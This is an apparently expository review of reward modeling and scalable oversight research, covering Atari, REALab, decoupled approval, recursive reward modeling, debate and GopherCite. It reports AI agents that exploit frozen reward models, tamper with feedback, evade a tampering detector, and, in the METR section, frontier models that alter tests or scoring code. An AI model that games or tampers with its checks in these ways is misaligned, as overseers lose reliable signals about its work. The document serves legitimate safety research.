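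The frozen model had already guided one agent to good play, but raters had corrected its errors only in the situations that agent reached. The second agent took a different path through the game, found uncorrected errors, and exploited them with no rater watching. Hero is a particularly useful case because its reward model looked well aligned in the plots. The plots show how well a model scores the play of one fixed agent, which turned out to be a poor predictor of how a new agent could exploit the model. One weakness was timing. A model can be right about the total reward over a minute of play but assign it at slightly the wrong moments, which an agent can exploit by repeating them.

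Lasting reward hacking appeared only when the reward model was frozen. With continuing feedback, the game score sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained many errors, but the agent recovered. Ibarz and colleagues concluded that keeping a person in the loop is effective against reward hacking in Atari games. DeepMind later collected fresh feedback in repeated rounds for Sparrow too. However, a rater can mark an exploit as bad only after the agent has shown it. This does no harm in Atari, but it means the method can't prevent an outcome that must not happen even once.

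### Asking about things that have not happened

The 2018 agenda listed avoiding such outcomes as one of its five challenges and suggested making up hypothetical situations for people to judge in advance. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) turned this suggestion into a working method. Siddharth Reddy did the work as an intern at DeepMind, with co-authors there and at the University of California, Berkeley.

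Their method, ReQueST, starts by letting an agent move at random, with no person involved. A neural network learns from the recordings what situations look like and how actions change them, so it can generate imaginary behaviour. The user labels each step of this behaviour as good, neutral or unsafe, and a group of reward models learns from the labels. When the user is satisfied, an agent uses the learned reward to plan its actions in the real environment.

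The method does not generate behaviour at random. It searches for four kinds of example:

- behaviour on which the reward models disagree, because a label there will teach them most;
- behaviour to which they give a very high reward, because some of it will be reward hacking that the user can correct;
- behaviour to which they give a very low reward, to check that they have understood what is unsafe;
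- behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled before.

For each kind, the search maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where τ is the imagined sequence of behaviour, J measures how well it serves the purpose, and p is how likely the generating network considers it. A large λ keeps the examples realistic. A small one allows stranger examples, which may reveal more but which a person may be unable to make sense of.

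In the main safety test, an agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a square and avoid a trap near the opposite corner. During training it started beside the goal, so it almost never came near the trap. During testing it started beside the trap. ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe positions without visiting any of them during reward learning, and its agent never entered the trap. Reward models trained in the usual way, on behaviour from the training environment, recognised none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time.

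The contrast is sharp because of how the researchers designed the task. The older method could collect feedback only on places the agent had been, and the agent had not been near the trap. Reddy and colleagues also tested a simpler method that could collect feedback on any position, as ReQueST could, but selected positions at random. It learned, though more slowly than ReQueST. The targeted search mattered more in a car-racing game with images, where random examples from the same network led to clearly worse driving.

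In all these experiments, the users were programs that labelled behaviour by the true reward, so the experiments could not test whether people would understand the imagined scenes, a concern raised in the 2018 agenda. The initial random exploration may also lead the agent into danger. Reddy and colleagues reply that one round of exploration can serve many later tasks, and that recordings of safe experts or past accidents could replace it.

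### Feedback within the agent's reach

All the experiments so far assume that the agent receives the feedback as the person gave it. Reward tampering breaks this assumption. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world that DeepMind's safety researchers built to study tampering.

Their running example is a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction. It could get better ratings by being more useful, or by getting the user addicted to games, which would make the user's wishes easier to predict and satisfy. The second option does not exist in ordinary reinforcement learning experiments, because nothing in the simulated world can affect the channel that carries the reward to the agent.

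REALab removes this channel. The agent collects apples in a three-dimensional world that also contains pairs of blocks, and the distance between the blocks in a pair stores the agent's current reward. The simulator moves one block to record each new value, which the agent then reads, but the agent can also pick up, push or throw the blocks. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, and moving the other falsifies every reading from then on. The blocks stand for anything that carries feedback in the real world, including the user's mind. Researchers can measure tampering as the difference between the value the simulator wrote and the value the agent read, because the simulator has access to both.

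This measure does not distinguish an agent that seeks out the blocks from one that bumps into them on its way to an apple. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each agent with a baseline that has no incentive to tamper.

They also discuss when tampering is likely outside the laboratory. More capable agents will find more ways to tamper. Tampering is harder to avoid when the feedback depends on things the agent has to handle anyway, as when the person giving feedback is also the person the agent must talk to. It also requires feedback that arrives while the agent is acting, so an agent that learns only from old recordings has little or no opportunity to influence them. In the Atari experiments, fresh feedback fixed reward hacking by letting people correct the reward model during training, but such feedback also gives the agent something to tamper with.

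### Judging one action and taking another

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues proposed a way to keep giving an agent feedback without giving it a reason to corrupt that feedback.

One is approval, the short-sighted training that TAMER used, in which a supervisor scores each action by how good it is in the long run. An agent trained this way gains nothing from crossing a room to reach the blocks, because the walk itself earns no approval. But if it is already next to them, it still gains from moving them at once.

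The other ingredient, decoupling, deals with this remaining temptation. The idea is easiest to see in a slower procedure in which the agent proposes an action, waits for the supervisor's score and only then acts. The action cannot affect its own score, because the score exists before the action happens. Waiting for a person at every step would be impractical, so decoupled approval gets the same effect by chance:

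1. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy. They may be different or the same.
2. It carries out one of them.
3. The supervisor scores the other, and the agent reads the score, which the executed action may have corrupted.
4. Training makes the scored action more or less likely according to that reading. The executed action gets no credit for it.

Suppose that an agent can either collect an apple, with a true approval of 1, or push a block, with a true approval of 0. Pushing the block adds 10 to whatever score the agent reads next. In ordinary training the agent reads 1 after collecting the apple and 10 after pushing the block, so it learns to push the block. With decoupling there are four possibilities:

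| Scored action | Executed action | True approval | Added by tampering | Score the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Apple | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Apple | Block | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Block | Apple | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Block | Block | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If the policy chooses each action half the time, all four rows are equally likely, and the average score is 6 for the apple and 5 for the block. Tampering has raised both averages by 5, so the apple keeps its true advantage of 1. A different mix of actions would change the size of the increase, but it would still be the same for both, so the agent gains nothing by pushing the block.

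The general proof takes one line. Write δ(s, k) for the true approval of the scored action k in situation s, and c for the amount that tampering adds. On average, the corruption changes the training update by

E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

where E stands for an average and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction of change that makes action k more likely under the policy π. The average splits into two factors because c depends only on the executed action, which the agent drew independently of k. The second factor is always zero, since probabilities add up to 1 and making one action more likely makes the others less so. What remains is the update that the agent would have received from δ alone. This is a statement about averages, and a single corrupted score can still push the policy the wrong way.

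The argument assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the supervisor's score for every action. If pushing the block instead raised only the score for pushing blocks, the apple's average would be 1, and the block's would be 10 times the share of steps on which the agent pushes it. Once that share exceeded one in ten, the block would score higher and the agent would again have an incentive to tamper. The assumption would hold fairly well for an assistant that gets its user into the habit of rating everything highly, but not for one that persuades its user to value a particular kind of service. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of corruption violate the assumption, but no method can learn from feedback that tampering may alter in arbitrary ways.

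They tested the method in a REALab task with small apples worth 1 point each and a large apple, behind a door, worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the value the agent read ever differed from the true value by more than 10. The agents used two standard learning algorithms: Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
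|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Comparison agent with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The comparison agent had no reason to tamper, so its 6 per cent rate roughly indicates how often blocks get moved by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate. Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from approval alone, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. Uesato and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, since short-sighted training helps less in tasks where a single action can have a large effect.

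The researchers trained a network to recognise tampering, and it detected every case when tested on a separate agent. They then used it to penalise a new agent during training and to end the episode whenever it detected tampering with high confidence. The new agent eventually learned to spin between the two blocks and nudge each a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. The detector's failure resembles what happened with frozen reward models. Decoupled approval does not depend on anyone recognising tampering, and the supervisor in these experiments did not try to.

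That supervisor was a network trained beforehand with access to the true rewards, so it could already estimate how good each action was. A human supervisor would face the credit assignment problem again, which is the drawback of this protection against tampering.

### Tampering after 2020

In 2018, Leike and colleagues rightly called the known examples of tampering "somewhat contrived". REALab, which stored rewards in blocks on the floor, was contrived too. That description no longer fits, because language models now write and run software, and the tests that score their work are often files on the same computer. Kumar and colleagues considered this situation risky because the feedback depends on things the agent has to handle anyway. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models had altered tests or scoring code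 and had found stored answers instead of solving the task. Changing the scoring code is tampering in the 2018 sense, and it didn't require an exotic bug like the kind found in Super Mario World. Reports of similar behaviour continued in 2026.

Google DeepMind returned to short-sighted training in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). The method rewards each step of a task separately, using an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later instead of the later reward itself. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were too easy. MONA removed this incentive because success in the second step no longer counted towards the reward for the first. The method targets hacks that take several steps to set up. A model that can reach the scoring code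 in a single step still has an opportunity to tamper with it, as did the approval agents in REALab that happened to be standing next to a block.

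## Recursive reward modeling: judging work that people cannot judge alone

Raters in the Atari experiments could pick the better of two clips in a few seconds. Leike and colleagues wanted reward modeling to eventually work for tasks whose results people cannot judge by looking. Machine code is too technical for most people to read, a corporate network has too many parts, and a new gene released into an ecosystem may show its effects only much later. For such tasks they proposed recursive reward modeling, in which agents that have already been trained help the user judge the results.

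### How the recursion works

The user trains agent 1 with ordinary reward modeling, on a task they can judge without help. Agent 1 then helps the user judge the work of agent 2. The user's assisted judgements train a reward model, and agent 2 learns from that model's scores. From then on, agent k−1 helps the user judge agent k. The helper might look up relevant facts, summarize a large amount of material, interpret agent k's inner workings or solve a smaller problem for the user. Leike and colleagues thought it might make more sense in practice to train all the agents together, and the agents could be copies of one network in different roles.

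Later accounts sometimes describe recursive reward modeling as a stack of reward models. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how autonomous language-model systems fail, for example, describes a hierarchy in which a higher-level model supervises each reward model. The 2018 version instead puts the user between the levels. The helper informs the user, and the user's judgement trains the next reward model, so the user can reject bad help if they notice it.

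The paper's main example is an agent that learns to write fantasy novels. Judging a draft directly would mean reading the whole book, and training needs judgements of many drafts. The user could instead rely on help of this kind:

| The helper's task | What it saves the user | Why it is easier than writing the novel |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize the plot | Reading the whole book to follow the story | The events already exist and only need retelling |
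| Check spelling and grammar | Proofreading hundreds of pages | The rules are known, and most mistakes show within a sentence |
| Summarize how the characters develop | Tracking each character from chapter to chapter | Somebody else has invented the characters |
| Assess the flow of the prose | Reading long stretches for style alone | It takes no plot or characters, only a response to existing text |

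Each task concerns one aspect of the book and requires far less writing than the book itself. Leike and colleagues add that most educated people could do this work, which is not true of writing a novel.

The helpers need training too, but a user who has not read the novel can't tell whether a plot summary is accurate. One solution is to divide the task again, so that one agent summarizes short passages, which a person can check in minutes, and another combines the results. The recursion ends when the pieces are small enough for a person to judge alone.

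The user also has to make a complete list of the aspects to check. If no helper checks whether the plot is original, the agent could score well by retelling an existing book. Leike and colleagues suggest using agents for this too, with one proposing how to divide up the judging and another looking for what the proposal leaves out. Users could also judge the division later by its real-world results.

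"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" compares recursive reward modeling to a company in which managers evaluate only the people who report to them, using information from other teams. The user trains employees, teaches managers how to evaluate and instructs the chief executive. As the hierarchy grows, the user does a smaller share of the judging and leaves more details to agents they have come to trust. A company of competent people can do work that no single person could do or even evaluate quickly. But a manager who depends on written reports can end up rewarding whoever writes the most flattering ones.

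### The analogy with complexity theory

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are, offers a way to describe what helpers add. A problem belongs to the class NP if anyone can quickly check a proposed solution, however long it takes to find one. The round trips through a network discussed earlier are an example. In logical notation, such a problem asks whether

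∃x. φ(x)

is true, meaning that there is some x that passes the test φ. In ordinary reward modeling the agent proposes x and the user applies the test.

With one helper, the formula becomes

∃x ∀y. φ(x, y)

or "there is an x such that, for every y, the test succeeds". A commenter under Vika's forum post could not see why a helper should correspond to "for every". Leike answered with an example. One agent proposes a plan x, and a helper names the plan's largest weakness y. The user checks whether y really is a weakness and how serious it is, then accepts or rejects the plan. The planning agent wins if the user accepts the plan, and the helper wins if the user rejects it.

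A perfect helper would find a fatal weakness whenever one exists. If its best objection fails, every other objection would fail too, which is what "for every y" requires. The user therefore examines only one objection, even though a plan may have a million possible weaknesses. Judging that objection might require help from another agent, which would add a third quantifier ("there is" or "for every"), and each further level of help would add another.

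Leike and colleagues note that practically every formal statement mathematicians care about has this form, with a finite number of alternating quantifiers. They take this as a sign that recursive reward modeling could cover a very wide range of tasks.

The analogy assumes that agents find the best action at every level. In the forum discussion, Christiano pointed out that finding the action with the highest reward is NP-complete for an arbitrary reward function. If the reward function can itself call on a solver for such problems, the task moves up to a harder class, and each further level moves it up again. He called the analogy loose because trained agents don't find the best action at each level. If the helper misses the fatal weakness, the user accepts a bad plan, and training then encourages the planning agent to produce more plans like it.

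The theory also assumes that the final test φ is correct, but a person can misjudge even a well-chosen objection. The analogy therefore describes what ideal agents and an ideal judge could settle, and it gives no evidence that training will produce such agents.

### How errors could build up

Each agent learns from judgements that the previous agent helped to form, so a mistake low in the hierarchy can spread upwards. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each level independently preserved 95 per cent of what matters to the user, ten levels would preserve about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰). At 99 per cent per level, they would preserve about 90 per cent.

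Real errors would probably not be independent. If every level overlooked the same 5 per cent, ten levels would lose no more than one level would. But each new agent is trained to score highly with an assisted evaluator, so it may learn to exploit the assistant's mistakes, and even a rare kind of mistake could cause a large loss.

Leike and colleagues call error accumulation an important open question. They suggest using groups of agents instead of a single helper, and training agents specifically to find and counteract mistakes. Groups help most when their members make different mistakes, so copies of the same agent would be a poor choice.

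The aim is for small mistakes to shrink instead of grow. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each level adds 5 percentage points of error, but corrections remove half the error inherited from the level below. The total error would be 5 points at the first level, 7.5 at the second and 8.75 at the third, and it would stay below 10 however many levels followed.

Leike and colleagues argue that if errors stay within a limit and reward modeling produces aligned agents, one could reason about the whole hierarchy as in a proof by induction: the first agent is aligned, and if agent k−1 is aligned, so is agent k. Research would have to establish both conditions.

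### Amplification, debate and the exchange with Wei Dai

Wei Dai asked whether the proposal differed from Paul Christiano's earlier one, and Leike replied that he was not entirely sure. His team had understood Christiano's idea, iterated amplification, as something quite different, which their paper calls imitating expert reasoning. Such a system might answer "How many pineapples are there in Denmark?" by asking how many people live there, how many pineapples each person eats in a year and how long the fruit stays in storage. It would answer these questions in the same way and combine the results, copying steps that an expert had demonstrated.

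Recursive reward modeling lets the agent reach its result by any method, so no one has to demonstrate their reasoning. The user divides up only the work of judging the result. Imitating an expert's steps should make a system easier to understand and trust, but Leike and colleagues doubted that this approach would always be competitive, since it depends on the quality of the expert's reasoning.

Christiano answered that iterated amplification was meant to be broader than this. It alternates between amplification and distillation. Amplification makes an agent more capable, for example by letting it split a task into pieces and give each piece to a copy of itself. Distillation uses this stronger but slower system to train an efficient new agent. In recursive reward modeling, the user with a helper is the amplified system, and training the next agent on their judgements is the distillation.

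The result is aligned only if both operations preserve alignment and amplification produces a teacher smart enough to train the agent. Christiano liked this division because each half looked easier than the whole problem, though he expected at least one half to contain almost all the difficulty.

In debate, another approach, two copies of an agent take turns making short statements about a question, and a person then picks the more truthful and useful speaker as the winner. The method depends on telling the truth being easier than lying. Leike and colleagues asked whether this holds beyond facts that are easy to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

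Leike acknowledged that a helper that attacks a plan also resembles a debater. But helpers can do other jobs, their work need not be text, and the person is more closely involved than in debate. Christiano said that he and Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed debate, considered it nearly equivalent to iterated amplification, in that probably both would work or neither would. DeepMind's Sparrow team later also discussed dialogue as a means of supervision.

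None of these methods removes Wei Dai's other concern, that people judge sensibly only in a limited range of circumstances. He noted that Christiano's programme at least tried to address part of the problem. Leike said that people in such a system must either be aligned themselves or notice when their judgement is unreliable and then ask for more help or use another procedure.

Recursive reward modeling could help a person judge well in more situations, because helpers can explain unfamiliar ones. It also makes Wei Dai's concern more pressing, because a user high in the hierarchy sees most of the evidence through helpers, including evidence of whether the user's own judgement has failed.

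### Summaries of whole books

OpenAI, where Leike had moved, tested something close to the helper that summarizes a novel's plot. He and Christiano managed the team. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a version of the language model GPT-3 to summarize fiction. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized each passage, then combined the summaries in groups, usually in three rounds, until one summary of the book remained.

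Human labelers wrote example summaries and chose between pairs of the model's summaries. The researchers trained the model on the examples and used reward modeling to train it on the choices. To judge a summary at a higher level, a labeler read the model's summaries from the level below instead of the original text. Having labelers read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much for each piece of training data.

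For the final test, the researchers chose 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model had not seen in training. Two labelers read each book in full and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. The best model received a 6 for over 5 per cent of its summaries and a 5 for over 15 per cent. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes a 6 as similar to the average human-written summary. But on average the model's summaries were significantly worse than human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

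These results support the idea that labelers with assistance can train a model on a task too long for them to check in full. The final raters had read the books, so they could have noticed if the model had learned only to please people who hadn't. For the largest model, reinforcement learning clearly worked better than imitating human summaries. The experiment didn't include a comparison model trained by people who had read the full books, so it doesn't show how much quality was lost by using labelers who hadn't.

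The experiment's whole-book summaries were rated significantly lower than any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to mistakes adding up from level to level. In *Pride and Prejudice*, the model saw only a short passage and read a request for a character's "hand" as a proposal of marriage. The wider chapter makes clear that the request is an invitation to dance.

The labelers could not correct such mistakes at higher levels, because their instructions were to judge each summary only against the text the model had received. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to treat the lower-level summaries as help and let labelers consult the book. They chose the simpler design because their models could read only short texts and because the alternative would have made the labelers' work harder. This choice removed a safeguard of recursive reward modeling, the user's chance to reject bad help.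 Training on all levels also did no better than training on only the first group of passages and the summary that combined them.

### Critiques written by a model

Another OpenAI team, which again included Leike, tested a model that points out flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on people's written criticisms of short summaries. They then asked labelers to find as many flaws as they could in new summaries, either alone or with eight suggestions from the model. Some of these summaries were written by the model, some by people, and some by people who had deliberately hidden a flaw.

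Labelers who had the model's help found about 50 per cent more flaws, and they found the hidden flaws 45 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent without help. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71 per cent of criticisms valid with help and 73 per cent without, so the extra criticisms were not simply bad ones that labelers had accepted from the model. With help, labelers found flaws in 78 per cent of the summaries written by the model, up from 54 per cent, and their average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

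The researchers knew which flaws were hidden, so this is fairly strong evidence that a helper can improve human judgement. It is less clear how much the help would improve a reward model. The researchers first tried a task in which people compared answers, the usual form of feedback, but found it harder to work with. Finding more flaws in each of two answers doesn't guarantee a better choice between them.

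A helper also has to keep up with the agent it helps to judge. In this study, larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, but their ability to criticize their own work improved faster. Saunders and colleagues did not know whether the same would happen if models learned both skills through reinforcement learning.

They also found signs that models could often detect a poor answer without writing a criticism that showed a person what was wrong with it. This gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. It is a serious limitation for recursive reward modeling, because the user benefits only from what the helper can explain.

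*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that a simpler form of help also worked. In its experiment, people who answered questions after chatting with an unreliable language model did substantially better than either the model alone or people without it. This supports assisted judgement in general, though *Confirmation bias* notes that the benefits in other studies of people working with AI depended heavily on the task.

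### Weak models judging strong ones

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so later researchers often used weaker language models as judges. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues did this at Google DeepMind in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). The judge chose between two answers to each question. There were nine tasks with 128 questions each, covering reading, mathematics, logic and questions about images.

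They compared three arrangements. In debate, two copies of a strong model argued for opposite answers. In consultancy, one strong model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask the model questions. In the third, the judge answered without help.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task, but consultancy was an easy baseline to beat because half the consultants defended wrong answers. Debate compared much less favourably with unaided judging. When the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, debate usually helped, though judges did better still when they read the article themselves. On text questions without hidden information, debate made GPT-3.5 slightly more accurate as a judge, had no statistically significant effect on Gemini Pro 1.0, and made the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, less accurate. Extra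 rounds of argument made no significant difference.

When the consultant could choose which answer to defend, judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. A user who relies on an agent's own account of its work faces a similar problem. When a second model argued against the chosen answer, judges caught many more wrong answers, though they also rejected more right ones. This supports using an independent helper, but the study as a whole only weakly supports the claim that judges do better with such help than alone. Kenton and colleagues did not train any model on the judgements, and they suspected that judges might improve with practice at judging debates.

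*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found larger gains with a design close to Leike's example of a plan and its weakness. A strong model proposed solutions to 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers compared this setup with one in which the judge heard only the strong model defend its own solution. The researchers measured accuracy with a score that gives equal weight to spotting correct and incorrect solutions.

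The critic improved this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, including one in which Claude Opus 4.6 argued and Opus 4.5 judged. In these three pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This is especially useful in training, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches a model to produce more like it. A single criticism gave almost all the benefit, and further argument had no measurable effect.

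In the other two pairings, the critic made no significant difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarize the critique instead of checking it. These judges also checked solutions much less often after receiving a critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a helper can weaken the checking it is supposed to support.

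The same paper reports that Engels and colleagues (2025) studied nested oversight, in which each system supervises a stronger one, in four games. For a given difference in ability, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but it succeeded less often in every game as the supervised system became stronger. This is evidence against assuming that a long hierarchy will work just because one level does.

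*Trustworthy Agentic AI* says it is too early to rank debate, recursive reward modeling and process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. Process reward models have done well in mathematics, where people or programs can often check each step, but open-ended work by agents often lacks steps that can be checked this way. The 2026 critic experiment similarly used code and puzzles because a program could establish whether the judge was right. It does not show whether a critic would help with creative writing or designing scientific experiments, which are close to the novel and the research paper that Leike and colleagues used as examples in 2018.

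## GopherCite: answers that quote their evidence

By 2021 DeepMind's alignment researchers were turning from games to language models. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues gave their reasons in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021). Most earlier safety research had assumed an agent that acts in the physical world on a person's behalf, but they considered agents that can only write text. Language models were improving quickly, and companies can release software faster than robots. An agent confined to text also has fewer ways to take control of its surroundings, though it might persuade someone to give it more freedom. It might also explain its behaviour, if training gives it a reason to do so truthfully.

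Kenton and colleagues worried particularly about deception. By their definition, an agent deceives a person, intentionally or not, if it leads them to respond as though something false were true and benefits from the response, for instance by earning more reward. Training on human approval could produce this behaviour because a simple lie is sometimes more convincing than a complicated truth. They hoped that debate between two agents would help, and added that an agent might have to look up information and cite evidence to refute a lie. GopherCite, which DeepMind presented a year later, looks up information and cites evidence but does not debate another agent.

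The people had changed too. Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021 after four years at DeepMind, according to the podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind. He was at OpenAI in April 2019, when he gave the talk *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019), and by March 2021 he was a co-author of "Alignment of Language Agents" at DeepMind, where he came to lead the scalable alignment team. He had given Leike and colleagues detailed feedback on the 2018 proposal, and he later co-authored both the GopherCite and Sparrow papers. GopherCite's training follows the approach of a 2019 OpenAI paper he co-wrote on training language models from human preferences. *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022) presents GopherCite as one of three projects meant to bring debate closer to working.

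### Gopher and its confident mistakes

GopherCite starts from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters that Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) describe in *Scaling Language Models*. They tested Gopher on 152 tasks and found that it beat the best earlier language models on about 81 per cent of those with comparable results. They wrote that a central motivation for the work was that language models could be a powerful tool for developing safe AI. People use language to explain subtle wishes to each other, so a machine has to be able to discuss such wishes if it is to follow them.

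Gopher was trained to continue text, so when asked "What am I thinking?", it produced something like a blog post. The researchers therefore put a written prompt before each conversation that described Gopher's role and showed it being polite and declining some questions. With the prompt, Gopher could hold a decent conversation, but it often gave wrong answers without expressing any doubt. It named Naomi Osaka as the winner of the 2021 US Open, which Emma Raducanu won. The tournament took place after DeepMind had collected Gopher's training text, so the text couldn't have included the result. Gopher also gave the value of e^(iπ) + 1 as 2 instead of 0. When the user asked whether it had any uncertainty about its answers so far, it replied that it had none.

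Rae and colleagues trained a second version to imitate conversations selected from the web, but it wasn't clearly better. In 1,400 ratings, people preferred it to the prompted version exactly half the time.

### Why ask for a quotation?

Errors like these are a problem for reward modeling as well as for users. A rater who compares two fluent answers to a factual question has to know the subject or research it. Otherwise, they will probably choose the answer that sounds better, and the reward model will learn to score answers on how they sound.

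With a quotation, raters only have to read the answer and a short passage, then decide whether the passage is enough to establish the answer. In *WebGPT*, a paper on a similar system at OpenAI, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) argue that people can judge whether a source supports a claim much more easily than whether the claim is true. Unambiguous instructions are also easier to write for checking support, so raters agree more often and developers need fewer comparisons.

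GopherCite is a small example of the assisted judgement that Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018. The same model answers the question and finds the evidence for judging the answer. This creates a predictable weakness, because the model is rewarded for choosing a passage that persuades the rater.

Menick and colleagues asked raters two things about each answer. It was plausible if it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation. It was supported if the quotation alone was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. An answer could pass either test and fail the other:

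- Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside, and quoted a page that says so. The answer is supported but not plausible, because it explains nothing.
- Asked on what day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", it gave a date in March 1977 and quoted some lines of the poem that contain no date. The answer is plausible but not supported.

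The main measure of success is the share of answers that are both supported and plausible.

Raters were not allowed to use a search engine, and they saw the title of the quoted page but not its address. Like the raters, the reward model received the quotation but not the rest of the page, which kept it from relying on information that users lack. As a result, neither the raters nor the reward model could detect when the next sentence on the page contradicted the quotation.

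### From a question to an answer

In its finished form, GopherCite works as follows:

1. The system sends the user's question to Google Search, word for word, and fetches the text of up to ten results.
2. The language model reads a long stretch of one page and drafts an answer with a quotation. It goes through the pages in turn, several times over, until it has as many drafts as the developers want, typically 16 or 64.
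3. The reward model scores every draft.
4. The user sees the draft with the highest score. If even this one scores below a chosen threshold, the system can reply "I don't know" instead.

Each draft is a single piece of text, in which special markers separate the answer, the title of the page and the quotation. The model writes them in that order, so the probability of a draft is

P(answer, quotation | question, pages) = P(answer | question, pages) × P(quotation | answer, question, pages)

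The second factor means the model picks a quotation to fit an answer it has already written. Developers can use this to make the model find evidence for someone else's claim. But the quotation may not be the reason the model gave that answer, and Menick and colleagues don't claim that it is.

GopherCite guarantees that quotations are genuine by limiting which words the model can write. Once the model opens a quotation, the software blocks any next word that would not match a passage in the pages the model was given. For example, if a page contains the phrase "axial tilt of about 23.4°" only once and the model has copied "axial tilt of", it must write "about" to continue the quotation. Without this constraint, the largest model quoted perfectly about 75 per cent of the time after fine-tuning. A program can enforce exact copying because copying is easy to define, but raters judge whether the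 quotation supports the answer.

### Training on the raters' judgements

No suitable collection of questions, answers and quotations existed. Nakano and colleagues paid people to demonstrate the task, but the GopherCite team had Gopher produce its own examples. They prompted it with a handful of worked examples, had it write tens of thousands of answers, and kept about 5,000 that raters judged good. Most of the questions came from Natural Questions, a public collection of short factual questions that people typed into Google, and ELI5, a public collection of requests for explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

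The researchers chose raters who agreed with their own judgments. In the first round, 100 people in Britain with university degrees judged 20 pairs of answers that the researchers had already judged, and 24 people reached the required 85 per cent agreement. Further rounds brought the pool to 113 people, who supplied all the human ratings used in training. This gave the reward model cleaner data, but the preferences it learned were largely the researchers' own. That is probably acceptable for judging whether a passage proves a statement, but it would be harder to defend for questions on which reasonable people disagree.

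Training had three stages:

- **Supervised fine-tuning.** Gopher learned to imitate the good answers in only 60 training steps. Menick and colleagues stopped early so that the model would learn the format and keep the variety of its writing, which reranking needs.
- **The reward model.** A smaller version of Gopher, with 7 billion parameters, learned from 33,242 comparisons. A program made 5,817 of these from a fact-checking dataset, for example by pairing "yes" and "no" answers to a question with the same quotation. The reward model also learned to predict whether raters would find an answer both supported and plausible.
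- **Reinforcement learning.** The fine-tuned model then trained against the reward model for 520 steps, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point and another for malformed or inexact quotations. Four-fifths of the questions in this stage came from ELI5.

The researchers then collected ratings of the improved model's answers and trained again. They ran the full cycle four times for short questions and twice more for explanations, which kept the feedback closer to the current model's answers. Frozen reward models had failed in the Atari experiments because they lacked such updates.

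### Which part of the training helped?

GopherCite's published headline results were that its answers were supported and plausible 80 per cent of the time on Natural Questions and 67 per cent of the time on ELI5. The two figures come from different versions of the system. The Natural Questions version used fine-tuning and reranking, and the ELI5 version added reinforcement learning.

| Version | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
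|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, one draft | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one draft | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuning, best of 64 drafts | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (Natural Questions) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Reference answers with quotations from Wikipedia | 83.5% | – |

Reranking was the most effective single addition. On Natural Questions, it raised the fine-tuned model's score by almost 30 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by about 10. Reinforcement learning is still worth using where generating 64 drafts per question for reranking would take too much compute.

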